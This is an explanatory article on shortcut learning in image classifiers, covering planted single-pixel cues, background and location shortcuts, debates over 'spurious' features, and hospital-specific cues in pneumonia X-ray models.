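# Shortcut learning in deep networks: single-pixel cues, memorised labels and classification by background

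## What counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a neural network to solve its training task by a rule that its makers did not intend and that fails when conditions change. A network trained to tell cows from camels may instead sort the photographs by whether they show grass or sand. Researchers first studied such failures under several names, including dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its questioner's movements. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that these were largely one phenomenon, and proposed a common definition. Much of the classic evidence comes from image classifiers, where the failures are easy to show.

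### How a network learns and how people test it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. In deep learning the program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. Engineers collect a training set of many photographs, each with its correct label, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels, without anyone writing a rule for recognising a cow, for example.

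A formula called the loss measures the disagreement. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy. The network spreads a probability over the possible labels, and the loss on one photograph is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct label. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69; at 0.99 the loss is 0.01, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The training loss $L(\theta)$ is the average over all photographs, with $\theta$ standing for the parameters. Gradient descent starts from random parameters, works out for each one whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all of them a short step in the direction that lowers it:

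$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Training repeats this many times, usually on small batches of photographs.

The loss depends only on $p$, the probability the network gives the correct label. If one network gives "cow" a probability of 0.99 because of the horns and another gives it 0.99 because of the grass, both have the same loss on that photograph. According to Geirhos and colleagues, which rule a network tends to learn depends on the combination of its architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimiser (the particular version of gradient descent). Their combined effect is called inductive bias.

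A network could also reach low training loss by memorising the examples, so engineers hold back a random part of the data and test the network on it. This ordinary test is called an i.i.d. test. Because the split is random, any regularity in the training photographs also holds in the test photographs, even if nobody noticed it. A shifted test, or out-of-distribution test, uses examples in which someone has changed such a regularity, for example by photographing cows on a beach.

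### The nested sets, and a network that sorts by location

A trained network implements a decision rule that maps every possible input to a label. Geirhos and colleagues arrange these rules in nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, most of them useless. A smaller set contains the rules that give the right answers on the training set. Some of these fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting. The rules that also pass this ordinary test form a still smaller set. The intended solution belongs to that set and passes shifted tests too. A shortcut is a rule that passes the ordinary test but fails a shifted test on which the intended solution succeeds.

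One demonstration of a shortcut used white stars and moons on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. The training set had 4,000 images, half of each shape. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The researchers trained a fully connected network (one in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before) with three layers of 1,024 units. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and also did well on new images with the same layout. But it had learned to classify the shapes by their position, so its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, when the researchers placed stars and moons at random over the whole canvas.

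Location is easy to compute from raw pixels. Subtracting the total brightness of the two moon quarters from that of the two star quarters gives a positive number when the image shows a star. Recognising an outline anywhere in the image takes much more computation. *Shortcuts*, a companion essay for general readers in The Gradient, adds that location and shape were both valid solutions under the training setup, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. People expect it to because they sort objects by shape themselves.

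A second network, trained on the same images, scored 100% on both tests. It was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters at every position, and it averaged their responses over the whole canvas before the last layer, which removed most information about location. More than one rule fit the training data, and the architecture determined which one the network learned.

The toy problem has other solutions. Stars are larger than moons, so counting white pixels would work. The table shows how five possible rules would perform on two shifted tests.

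| Rule | Training images | Ordinary test | Random positions | Random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | guessing | guessing | guessing | guessing |
| Look the image up in a stored list | correct | guessing | guessing | guessing |
| Location | correct | correct | guessing | correct |
| Number of white pixels | correct | correct | correct | fails |
| Shape | correct | correct | correct | correct |

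The score of 51.0% also rules out that the fully connected network was counting pixels, since counting would still have worked after the positions changed. A shifted test exposes only the shortcuts that its shift disrupts.

The sets also separate three well-known results. A network that classifies photographs by a single altered pixel does well on an ordinary test if the test photographs carry the same pixel. A network that recognises cows by the pasture behind them also does well if the cows in the test photographs are in pasture. Both networks have learned shortcuts. A network that fits randomly assigned labels has memorised its training set, and its rule belongs with the stored list in the table. Random labels have no connection with the images, so no rule can beat guessing on new images. Researchers still discuss the three results together because each network has a low training error,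 which is not enough to determine what it has learned.

An older example of shortcut learning comes from animals. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have at best crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour, which amounts to a shifted test. The story is thinly documented. Its source is a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019, and The Gradient places the experiment in a laboratory at Oxford. It is useful only as an illustration of how an animal can score well on a task without having the ability the task was meant to measure.

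### Majority groups, minority groups and the worst-group score

In the stars-and-moons images the misleading cue predicted the label perfectly, but real cues have exceptions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard illustration as a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a network minimises its training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Suppose there are 100 such photographs, 95 with the animal on its usual background and 5 with the backgrounds swapped. A rule that looks only at the background labels the 95 correctly and the 5 incorrectly.

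| Group | Photographs | Ground rule correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 47 | 47 | 100% |
| Camels on sand | 48 | 48 | 100% |
| Cows on sand | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Camels on grass | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 100 | 95 | 95% |

Cows on grass and camels on sand are the majority groups, where the ground matches the label, and cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where a classifier does worst. It is zero for a rule that classifies by the ground alone, because that rule gets every minority photograph wrong. A rule that uses the animal's shape and misclassifies one photograph in ten, whatever the ground, has an average and a worst-group accuracy of 90%. On an ordinary test, the ground rule scores 95% and the shape rule 90%. On a test with equal numbers in all four groups, the ground rule drops to 50% and the shape rule stays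 at 90%.

The five exceptions slightly complicate the nested sets, because a rule that uses only the ground gets them wrong and so does not quite fit the training set. A network that reaches zero training error must have classified them by using the animal or by memorising those photographs. A network can therefore rely on a shortcut to a greater or lesser degree.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A random test split would have contained so few of these images that the minority scores would have been very noisy, so for the test they divided each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds and weighted the average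 accuracy back to the training proportions. A standard network that classified every training image correctly had an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. A network that used only the background would have scored about 95% on average and zero on its worst group. The standard network had evidently learned something about birds, but its worst-group accuracy was only ten points above chance.

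### The dispute over the word "spurious"

Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the intended solution, which Geirhos and colleagues grant is "in the eye of the beholder", even if people often have clear expectations. The photographs alone don't determine which solution is intended. A surveyor mapping vegetation from holiday snapshots would want a network that uses the ground, so the cow would be the misleading cue.

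Most papers call the misleading cue a spurious feature, but they use "spurious" in different senses. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither quantity causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) starts from that meaning, but few other papers keep to it. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) reviewed 287 papers and found that 12 (4%) treated spuriousness as a causal matter. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it does not generalise to new data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it did harm (80), and that a human would not use it (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

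Different objections to shortcuts do not always apply to the same correlations. Bell and Wang give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the moon and neither causes the other, but the relation is stable and someone could use it to predict tides fairly well. A statistician would call it spurious, though an engineer may find it useful. They also discuss online abuse. Abusive posts mention minority groups disproportionately often, and this is a lasting fact about the internet, but a filter that relies on it will penalise harmless posts that mention the same groups. Human-likeness is an awkward standard for a medical system that its makers hope will outperform doctors.

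The disagreement is sharper for language data. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examined a proposal by Gardner and colleagues that any single word which correlates with a label does so spuriously, because context can always reverse what the word contributes. Suppose a collection of reviews by people who happen to like pizza includes "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. Both words are spurious under the proposal, but only "pizza" is under a causal definition. Words can also affect the label without predicting it. If exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use a negated verb ("wasn't great", "wasn't disappointing"), neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label by itself,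 although changing either one reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a similar distinction and argue that features on which the label does depend are the more common kind in language tasks. If they are right, training a model to ignore every suspect feature would often be a mistake.

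Once a network's purpose has been stated, a shifted test can check whether it has learned a shortcut, so the term is more than a name for behaviour somebody dislikes. If a network relies on pasture to recognise cows, for example, it should fail on cows at the beach, and that prediction can turn out false. Eisenstein himself treats stress tests and worst-subgroup scores as ways to apply domain knowledge. Geirhos and colleagues ask that a good shifted test have a clear shift, a well-defined intended solution and a level of difficulty that current models struggle with. The second requirement means that a purpose has to come first. White noise is a shift away from photographs, but it has no right answer, so it can't show whether a network has failed.

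Defining a shortcut as a cue that fails when the data shift works only if someone specifies the shift. Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely do so. They add that no rule can generalise to every conceivable data distribution, so every correlation would count as spurious if researchers could choose any test. Arjovsky and colleagues suggested comparing data from different sources to find unstable correlations. If cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's, the link between cows and grass varies, which marks it as unstable. Randomly mixing the two collections, as is normal practice, removes this evidence. People must still choose which countries to compare, and the comparison would miss a cue that is equally strong in all of them.

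*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which studies how to choose an algorithm from measured properties of a problem, builds the dependence on distribution shift into its definition by specifying one distribution for training and one for deployment. A feature is spurious if, once the core feature is known, it still carries information about the target in training but none in deployment. This makes the relevant shift explicit, but the definition misses some shortcuts. When the core feature fully determines the label, as shape does for stars and moons, no other feature can add information, even in training. Location would then not count as spurious, even though a network learned it and failed.

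Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, who note that the field still lacks a unified formal definition, avoid that gap by comparing two features through the network's behaviour where they conflict. With the ground and the animal as the two features, the calculation runs as follows. Take pairs of photographs with the same animal on different ground. Let $S_{\text{ground}}$ be the share of these pairs to which the network gives matching labels, minus the share whose true labels match. For the ground rule this is $0 - 1 = -1$. Next take pairs with different animals on the same ground and compute $S_{\text{animal}}$ in the same way, which gives $1 - 0 = 1$. The shortcut bias is

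$$\frac{S_{\text{animal}} - S_{\text{ground}}}{2} = \frac{1-(-1)}{2} = 1,$$

the maximum. A rule that reads the animal correctly scores zero. The weakness here is breadth. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, any network that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut feature relative to it. They take this as a sign of how common the risk is. It also means that the definition covers plain errors, since the network's own output will usually qualify as such a feature, and the line between shortcuts and overfitting disappears. The older definition by ordinary and shifted tests is less exact but keeps that line.

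In practice, shifted tests disagree about which methods work best. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies for methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. The best method on Waterbirds, the dataset of pasted birds, was the second worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. This is partly because a low worst-group score can have causes other than a shortcut. They trained one network in the standard way and another with extra weight on the small groups, then measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much better the reweighted network accounted for the worst group's labels. The gain was 1.32 on Waterbirds but −0.47 on NICO++, where discouraging the shortcut did not help at all. Worst-group scores on NICO++ are nevertheless very low (37.8% for the best method), so its images seem to be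 hard for some other reason.

A test can distinguish shortcut use from other failures if it records which mistakes a model makes as well as how many. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robot controllers that take spoken or written instructions along with camera images. Each task is paired with an irrelevant visual cue during training, and the cues are swapped between tasks in the test. The shortcut rate is the percentage of swapped trials in which the robot attempts the task associated with the cue instead of the instructed one. If the robot reaches for the right object but drops it, the success rate falls and the shortcut rate doesn't change.

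## Classifying photographs by a single pixel

People recognise objects mainly by their shape, even when colour or texture would do as well. Neural networks can also learn to rely on shape if it is the best guide to the labels in their training images. Malhotra and Bowers, two psychologists at the University of Bristol, tested whether networks still prefer shape when a meaningless cue also predicts the label (*The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, 2019). In the most extreme version, the cue was a single pixel. *Hiding a plane with a pixel* (Malhotra, Evans and Bowers, 2020) repeated and extended the experiments.

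### The marked photographs and the three tests

Both papers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten categories such as aeroplanes, cats and horses. The researchers enlarged the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, filling in the new pixels smoothly, to match the ImageNet photographs on which they had already trained their networks. They then replaced one of the 50,176 pixels in each image, choosing the new pixel's position and colour according to the image's category.

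In the first three experiments of 2019, this pixel was the same for every image in a category. All aeroplane images had a pixel of one colour at one position, and all cat images had a pixel of another colour at another position. In the fourth, the researchers drew the position and colour for each image from a normal distribution whose mean depended on the category, so the pixels in aeroplane images were similar but not identical. The 2020 paper used this variable pixel in its main experiments.

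The networks were VGG-16 and ResNet-101, two widely used convolutional networks with 16 and 101 layers. After training them on marked photographs, the researchers tested them on new photographs in three conditions. In the Same condition, each photograph carried the pixel of its own category, so this was an ordinary test. In the Diff condition, it carried the pixel of another category, so a photograph of a cat might have the pixel for dogs, and the two cues indicated different categories. In the NoPix condition, no pixel was added, so the networks could use only the photograph itself. The table shows how three simple rules would score.

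| Rule | Same | Diff | NoPix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the pixel | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Recognise the object, with 90% accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Guess | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With the fixed pixel, both networks matched the first row, with nearly perfect accuracy in the Same condition, zero in Diff and chance in NoPix. Results with the variable pixel of 2020 were similar. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the right pixel, at or below chance with a swapped one and near chance without one. ResNet-101 did somewhat better than VGG-16 in the NoPix condition, so it probably still made some use of the objects, but it lost most of its accuracy. Changing the optimiser or applying several standard methods against overfitting made no qualitative difference.

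### Why a score below chance is stronger evidence

The networks might have scored at chance in the NoPix condition even if they had learned something about objects such as aeroplanes. Every training photograph contained an added pixel, so its absence alone could have disrupted their answers. Another of the 2020 experiments suggests that a missing cue can have this effect. The researchers added random noise to whole images, with an average brightness that depended on the category, and the networks did worse on images with no noise than on images with the noise of the wrong category.

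Guessing would not produce the score of zero in the Diff condition. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test photographs, so a network that guessed would get about 1,000 right, give or take 30. To get none right, a network needs information that leads it to a wrong answer every time. The swapped pixel supplies that information, and the score shows that the object in the photograph almost never overrode it.

*Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) applies the same reasoning to photographs altered to make them useless for training. If the network classifies by the alteration, accuracy should be 100% when the alteration matches the label, 0% when it does not, and $1/K$ when it is random, where $K$ is the number of categories. A random cue is a better control than a missing one because the test images still contain the same kind of cue as the training images.

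A network can score exactly 10% in the Diff condition without guessing. Suppose it follows the pixel on eight photographs in nine and correctly recognises 90% of the objects in the rest. It would score 10% in the Diff condition and about 99% in the Same condition. The 2020 scores "at or below chance" are therefore consistent with heavy reliance on the pixel.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) examines a different weakness. The networks were trained on photographs without any planted cue. For each test photograph, the researchers then searched for one pixel that would change the network's classification. The search started with 400 candidate changes, each a position and a colour, and improved them over up to 100 rounds, using only the network's output probabilities. It succeeded on 22.6% to 35.2% of the original CIFAR-10 photographs, depending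 on the network, and on 16.0% of ImageNet photographs. This attack tailors the pixel to one photograph after training, whereas the Bristol pixel marked a whole category during training and the network learned to use it.

Malhotra and Bowers conjecture that the attacks work because some pixel values happened to correlate with a category in the original training data. If that were the whole explanation, the same pixel should fool a network on many photographs, and an attacker would have little need to search for a new pixel for each photograph.

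### Clean categories and earlier training

People bring experience from one task to another, so the researchers tested whether training a network on clean photographs of some categories would stop it from relying on the pixel in others. They left seven categories unaltered, marked the other three with a pixel, and trained VGG-16 on all ten. It classified the clean categories with nearly 90% accuracy, but it still relied on the pixel for the marked ones, scoring nearly 100% with it and below chance without it.

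The experiment's design probably explains the below-chance score. Every training image without an added pixel belonged to one of the seven clean categories. A network that had learned this would assign an unmarked photograph from a marked category to one of those seven, and would always be wrong. Because the absence of the pixel had also become a cue, the experiment was a particularly hard test of whether learning carries over to unmarked photographs.

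*DiagViB-6* (2021) is a benchmark that controls properties of the objects in its images, such as texture, position and size. In the study, two classes included examples that broke the link between the misleading property and the label, while a third class had no such examples. None of the networks transferred what they could learn from the first two classes to the third.

Training on clean photographs first did not help either. The researchers trained VGG-16 on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs to nearly 90% accuracy, then continued training it on the same photographs with a pixel added. Afterwards, its accuracy was 0% when the pixels were swapped and close to chance when there was no added pixel. Psychologists have called this effect catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s. The second phase did not penalise the network for forgetting, since it could reach a low loss using the pixel alone.

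These scores measure the network's outputs, but its inner layers could still encode some information about the objects. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested this on a network trained on photographs with a planted pixel. They replaced the last layer and trained the new one on 5,000 clean photographs, leaving the other layers unchanged. Accuracy on clean test photographs reached 47.7% at best, compared with 36.0% when they did the same to a network with random parameters. The earlier layers had therefore learned something about the objects from training with the pixel, though much less than they would have from ordinary training.

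### When only some of the photographs carry the pixel

One objection is that the researchers made the pixel a perfectly reliable cue. If every training photograph of an aeroplane carries the same pixel, classifying by that pixel is a correct solution to the task as given. Malhotra and colleagues accept part of this objection: they expect networks to use shape when it is the most predictive feature, and claim only that the networks have no built-in preference for shape.

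They also tested a less reliable version of the cue by fixing the pixel again but including it in only some of the training photographs. With the pixel in 90% of them, VGG-16 was about 70% accurate on clean photographs, compared with about 90% for a network trained without the pixel. Accuracy rose as the share of photographs with the pixel fell, but it had still not fully recovered when that share was 70%.

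When 90% of the training photographs have the pixel, a rule that follows it and otherwise guesses would classify 91% of the full set correctly. To do better, the network had to learn something from the roughly 5,000 photographs without the pixel, and it evidently did. The other 45,000 also showed objects such as aeroplanes and cats, but the network learned less from them than it would have without the pixel. Measuring how much less would require a second network trained on only the 5,000 unmarked photographs, which the paper does not include. If that network also reached about 70%, the first would have learned almost nothing about the objects from the marked photographs.

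The experiment addresses only half of the objection about reliability. The pixel was sometimes missing but never wrong, because no cat carried the dogs' pixel. A natural cue such as pasture, however, can appear behind the wrong animal. The experiment also cannot show that ordinary photographs contain similar cues. The researchers note that popular datasets have known biases and think that such cues "may well be present" in them, but testing this requires evidence from those datasets.

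Weight decay, a common technique that adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss, lowered accuracy on clean photographs further. The penalty is meant to steer training towards simpler rules that should carry over to new data. By this measure, a rule based on one pixel may well be the simpler one, in which case the penalty would favour it.

### Whether a single pixel is a faint signal

One pixel in 50,176 sounds like a needle in a haystack. The researchers call the enlarged images a much stronger test than the originals, in which the network has to find one pixel among 1,024. But the enlargement may also have made the pixel easier to detect. Each side of the image grew sevenfold, so about 49 smoothly varying pixels took the place of each original one. The added pixel came afterwards and stood out sharply from its neighbours. Consider a filter that subtracts the average of the eight surrounding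 pixels from the one in the centre:

$$r = x_{\text{centre}} - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} x_i$$

In a smooth image, $r$ is close to zero almost everywhere, but it is large at the added pixel if that pixel's colour differs from its surroundings. A convolutional network applies its filters at every position, so a single filter of this kind can find the pixel. The number of other pixels matters little if none of them triggers the filter.

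Smooth enlargement cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers obtained a very similar pattern when they trained VGG-16 from scratch on marked images of the original size. Image size did affect a different cue, in which they turned between 3% and 6% of the pixels black or white at random, with a different percentage for each category. This worked as a shortcut in the enlarged images but was much weaker in the small ones until the researchers strengthened it. This may be because the difference between neighbouring categories is smaller than the random variation in small images. If the ten percentages are evenly spaced, neighbouring categories differ by about 167 altered pixels in an enlarged image, where the random variation is about 46, but by only 3 or 4 pixels in a small image, where the random variation is about 7.

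Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of the choice of pixel in *One-Pixel Shortcut*. Their purpose was practical: they wanted to let people publish photographs that would be useless for training. They worked with CIFAR-10 images at their original size and searched for the best pixel for each category, trying eight extreme colours at each of the 1,024 positions. For category $k$ they chose the position and colour with the highest value of

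$$G_k = \frac{\text{average of } d}{\text{variance of } d}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the new colour and the original one in each photograph of the category. A high value means that the new pixel differs strongly from what was there before, and does so in nearly every photograph. The table shows how well a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-101, then classified clean test photographs.

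| Pixel in the training photographs | Accuracy on clean photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 94.0% |
| Best position and colour for each category | 15.6% |
| Best position, random colours | 46.2% |
| Random position and colour for each category | 50.7% (average of ten runs) |
| Same colour throughout a category, varying position | 85.3% |

The networks kept about half of their accuracy when the pixel was chosen at random, with wide variation between runs, and almost none when the pixel stood out. A single pixel can therefore be a strong or a moderate cue, depending on how consistently it differs from the rest of the image. A stable position strengthens the cue more than a stable colour does.

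Even a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of pixel values, can use the planted pixels. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues subtracted the original photographs and kept only the changes, a linear classifier sorted the changes into categories almost perfectly. On the clean photographs it reached only 53.9% accuracy, even on its own training data. The same study found another kind of planted pattern that also ruins training, although a linear classifier cannot sort it well, so a shortcut does not have to be linear.

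A network can use a signal too faint for people to notice. One of the fixed cues of 2019 was a noise pattern that changed each pixel's brightness by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. The pattern was identical throughout a category, and a network can combine thousands of such small, consistent changes. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers swapped the patterns. The single-pixel experiments are likewise best read as evidence that networks will use a strong but meaningless signal, even one that people overlook. They don't show that networks prefer weak signals to strong ones.

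Making the network larger did not help. Wu and colleagues trained versions of one architecture with 0.37 million to 146 million parameters, and accuracy on clean photographs stayed between 15% and 22% with no clear trend. Blanking out a random square in each training image, which sometimes hid the planted pixel, raised accuracy from 15.6% to 61.7%. Adding other random distortions raised it to 79.7%. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, left accuracy at 11.1% in its usual form. That form protects against small changes spread over the whole image, whereas the planted change was large and confined to one place.

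### Fixed filters in the first layer

If a network uses the pixel because its first layer can detect it, a different first layer should reduce the reliance. Malhotra and colleagues tried this by replacing the first layer of VGG-16 with Gabor filters, a standard model of cells in the early visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Each filter responds to stripes of a certain width and direction within a small area:

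$$g(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x_\theta^2+\gamma^2 y_\theta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x_\theta}{\lambda}+\varphi\right)$$

The cosine produces the stripes. The wavelength $\lambda$ sets their width and $\varphi$ sets their alignment. The exponential fades them out over a distance of about $\sigma$. The coordinates $x_\theta$ and $y_\theta$ are $x$ and $y$ rotated to the filter's direction, and $\gamma$ stretches the area. The bank had 64 filters, covering eight directions, four values of $\varphi$ and two of $\gamma$, and they were fixed during training. With a typical wavelength of 5 pixels, $\sigma$ is about 2 pixels, so each filter combines information from an area several pixels wide and one odd pixel has little effect on its output.

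The filters removed most of the reliance on the cue. At filter wavelengths of 4 or 5 pixels and above, accuracy was about the same whether images had the right pixel, a swapped pixel or none. The varying proportion of black and white pixels also no longer had an effect. Noise that shifted the brightness of the whole image still reduced accuracy somewhat, though less than before.

With the fixed filter layer, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from about 95% to about 70%. The researchers take this as a sign that ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from fine detail that people ignore. The experiment cannot establish how large that part is, because it also removed colour from the images and restricted each network to filters of one wavelength, both of which discard useful information. The filters limit which shortcuts are available, but the researchers don't claim that they produce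 a preference for shape. They expect that a network would still use any planted cue broad enough to pass through the filters.

### Predictive features that people fail to learn

For comparison with human vision, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) asked people in *Feature blindness* to sort artificial objects into five categories. Each object was made of 30 to 55 coloured patches arranged in five straight segments, and the arrangement of the segments gave each category its shape. A second feature also predicted the category: a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object. Twenty-five people took part in each version of the experiment. They saw each object for one second and learned from feedback over 300 trials.

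When shape and the second feature were equally reliable, participants used shape in three of the four versions. In those versions, they scored between 20% and 24% on objects with only the second feature, no better than guessing among five categories. In the fourth version, the second feature was the colour of the whole object, and about half of the participants relied on colour and half on shape. ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the same objects, favoured the second feature in all four versions.

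The researchers then made shape less reliable, so that it predicted the category in only 80% of the training images while the second feature always did. The network now relied almost entirely on the second feature. The human participants still used shape and ignored the second feature (the patch, segment or size), even though it now predicted the category better. A network first trained to favour shape still relied on the more predictive feature, even when the researchers froze every layer except the last.

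In another experiment, the researchers removed shape altogether and gave new groups of ten people 500 trials to learn a single feature. People scored 98.7% with the colour of the whole object and 52.4% with patch size, but only 21.5% with the colour of one segment and 17.5% with the marked patch. The network learned all four. Participants did no better with the segment and the patch when the researchers told them what to look for, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time and offered a larger bonus. In a separate check, people could point to the position of a single patch with an error of about a quarter of its width, so poor eyesight does not explain the low scores.

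The researchers think people fail to learn such features because they demand too much memory. To learn which segment colour belongs to which category, a person has to remember five colours from each image and compare them across many images. If so, people avoid these shortcuts partly because they are unable to use them, and their reliance on shape does not show that they are better at judging which features will remain reliable. The groups of participants were small, and they had far less practice than the network, which went through its 2,000 training images repeatedly until its loss stopped falling. The researchers allow that people might learn some of the features with much more training.

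### Planted patches in convolutional networks and transformers

The Bristol experiments used only convolutional networks. Vision transformers, now a common alternative, cut an image into tiles and combine information from all of them, usually with a code for each tile's position. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared both kinds with simple fully connected networks. They added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to small images from four collections, including CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, and gave the patch a different position for each category. They measured how much accuracy each network lost when the test images had no patch.

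All three kinds of network scored almost perfectly with the patch and much worse without it. Convolutional networks lost the least accuracy and transformers the most. Training in larger steps or for longer increased the loss of accuracy.

Later versions of the study are inconsistent about the effect of the position codes. The abstract of the workshop version by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2025), which has the same title, describes transformers without the codes as especially prone to the shortcut. A two-page version by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, repeats this in its summary, but in its results section, transformers with the codes did worst and those without them came close to convolutional networks. The results section is more plausible, because the patch differed between categories only in its position and a transformer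 without the codes has little information about where a tile belongs.

The ranking is uncertain. The measure does not account for how well each architecture would have done after training on clean images, so a network that is poor at recognising objects will seem more dependent on the patch. The comparison also did not include a test with swapped patches. The single-pixel results of Wu and colleagues do not show the same order. Two compact vision transformers trained with the planted pixel scored about 18% on clean photographs, slightly above the 11% to 16% of three modern convolutional networks. Suhail and Sethi have not yet tested larger models or naturally occurring cues.

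## Accidental cues in real datasets: hospital tags, watermarks and wording

Cues like the planted pixel also occur in datasets that nobody altered. The best-documented cases come from medicine, where researchers often combine images from several hospitals. Each hospital's equipment and routines leave traces in its X-rays, and if one hospital has more patients with a certain disease, those traces predict the diagnosis.

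Medical studies usually report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) alongside or instead of accuracy. The classifier gives every scan a score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If only one patient in a hundred is ill, a classifier can reach 99% accuracy by always giving the more common answer, but this doesn't raise its AUC.

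### Pneumonia scans that revealed their hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on scans from a third source, in Indiana.

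The cue was the hospital itself. About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of the NIH scans. A second network, trained only to name the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the test scans from each of the two. A rule that ignored the lungs and simply ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan reached an AUC of 0.861. For a rule with only two possible scores,

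$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

where $a$ is the share of pneumonia scans that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ is the share of the other scans that do. The pneumonia rates and the sizes of the test sets put $a$ at about 0.92 and $b$ at about 0.20, which gives 0.86.

The network scored much lower within each hospital, at 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans and 0.733 on NIH scans. Networks trained on only one hospital's scans did about as well on scans from that hospital (0.802 and 0.750). All scans from a single hospital have the same source, so the source can't help rank them. The score of 0.931 therefore depended heavily on comparisons between hospitals. But the combined network was not obviously worse at diagnosis, since it scored at least as well in Indiana as the other two did (0.725 and 0.756). Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so all three networks' scores there are imprecise.

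To isolate the effect of the cue, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
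| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The AUC at the training hospitals rose as the imbalance in pneumonia between them grew, whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so the rise can't be due to one hospital's cases being easier. This is the study's strongest evidence that the networks used the hospital to make their predictions. The Indiana scores fell as the imbalance grew, though their margins of error overlap.

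One clue to the hospital was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

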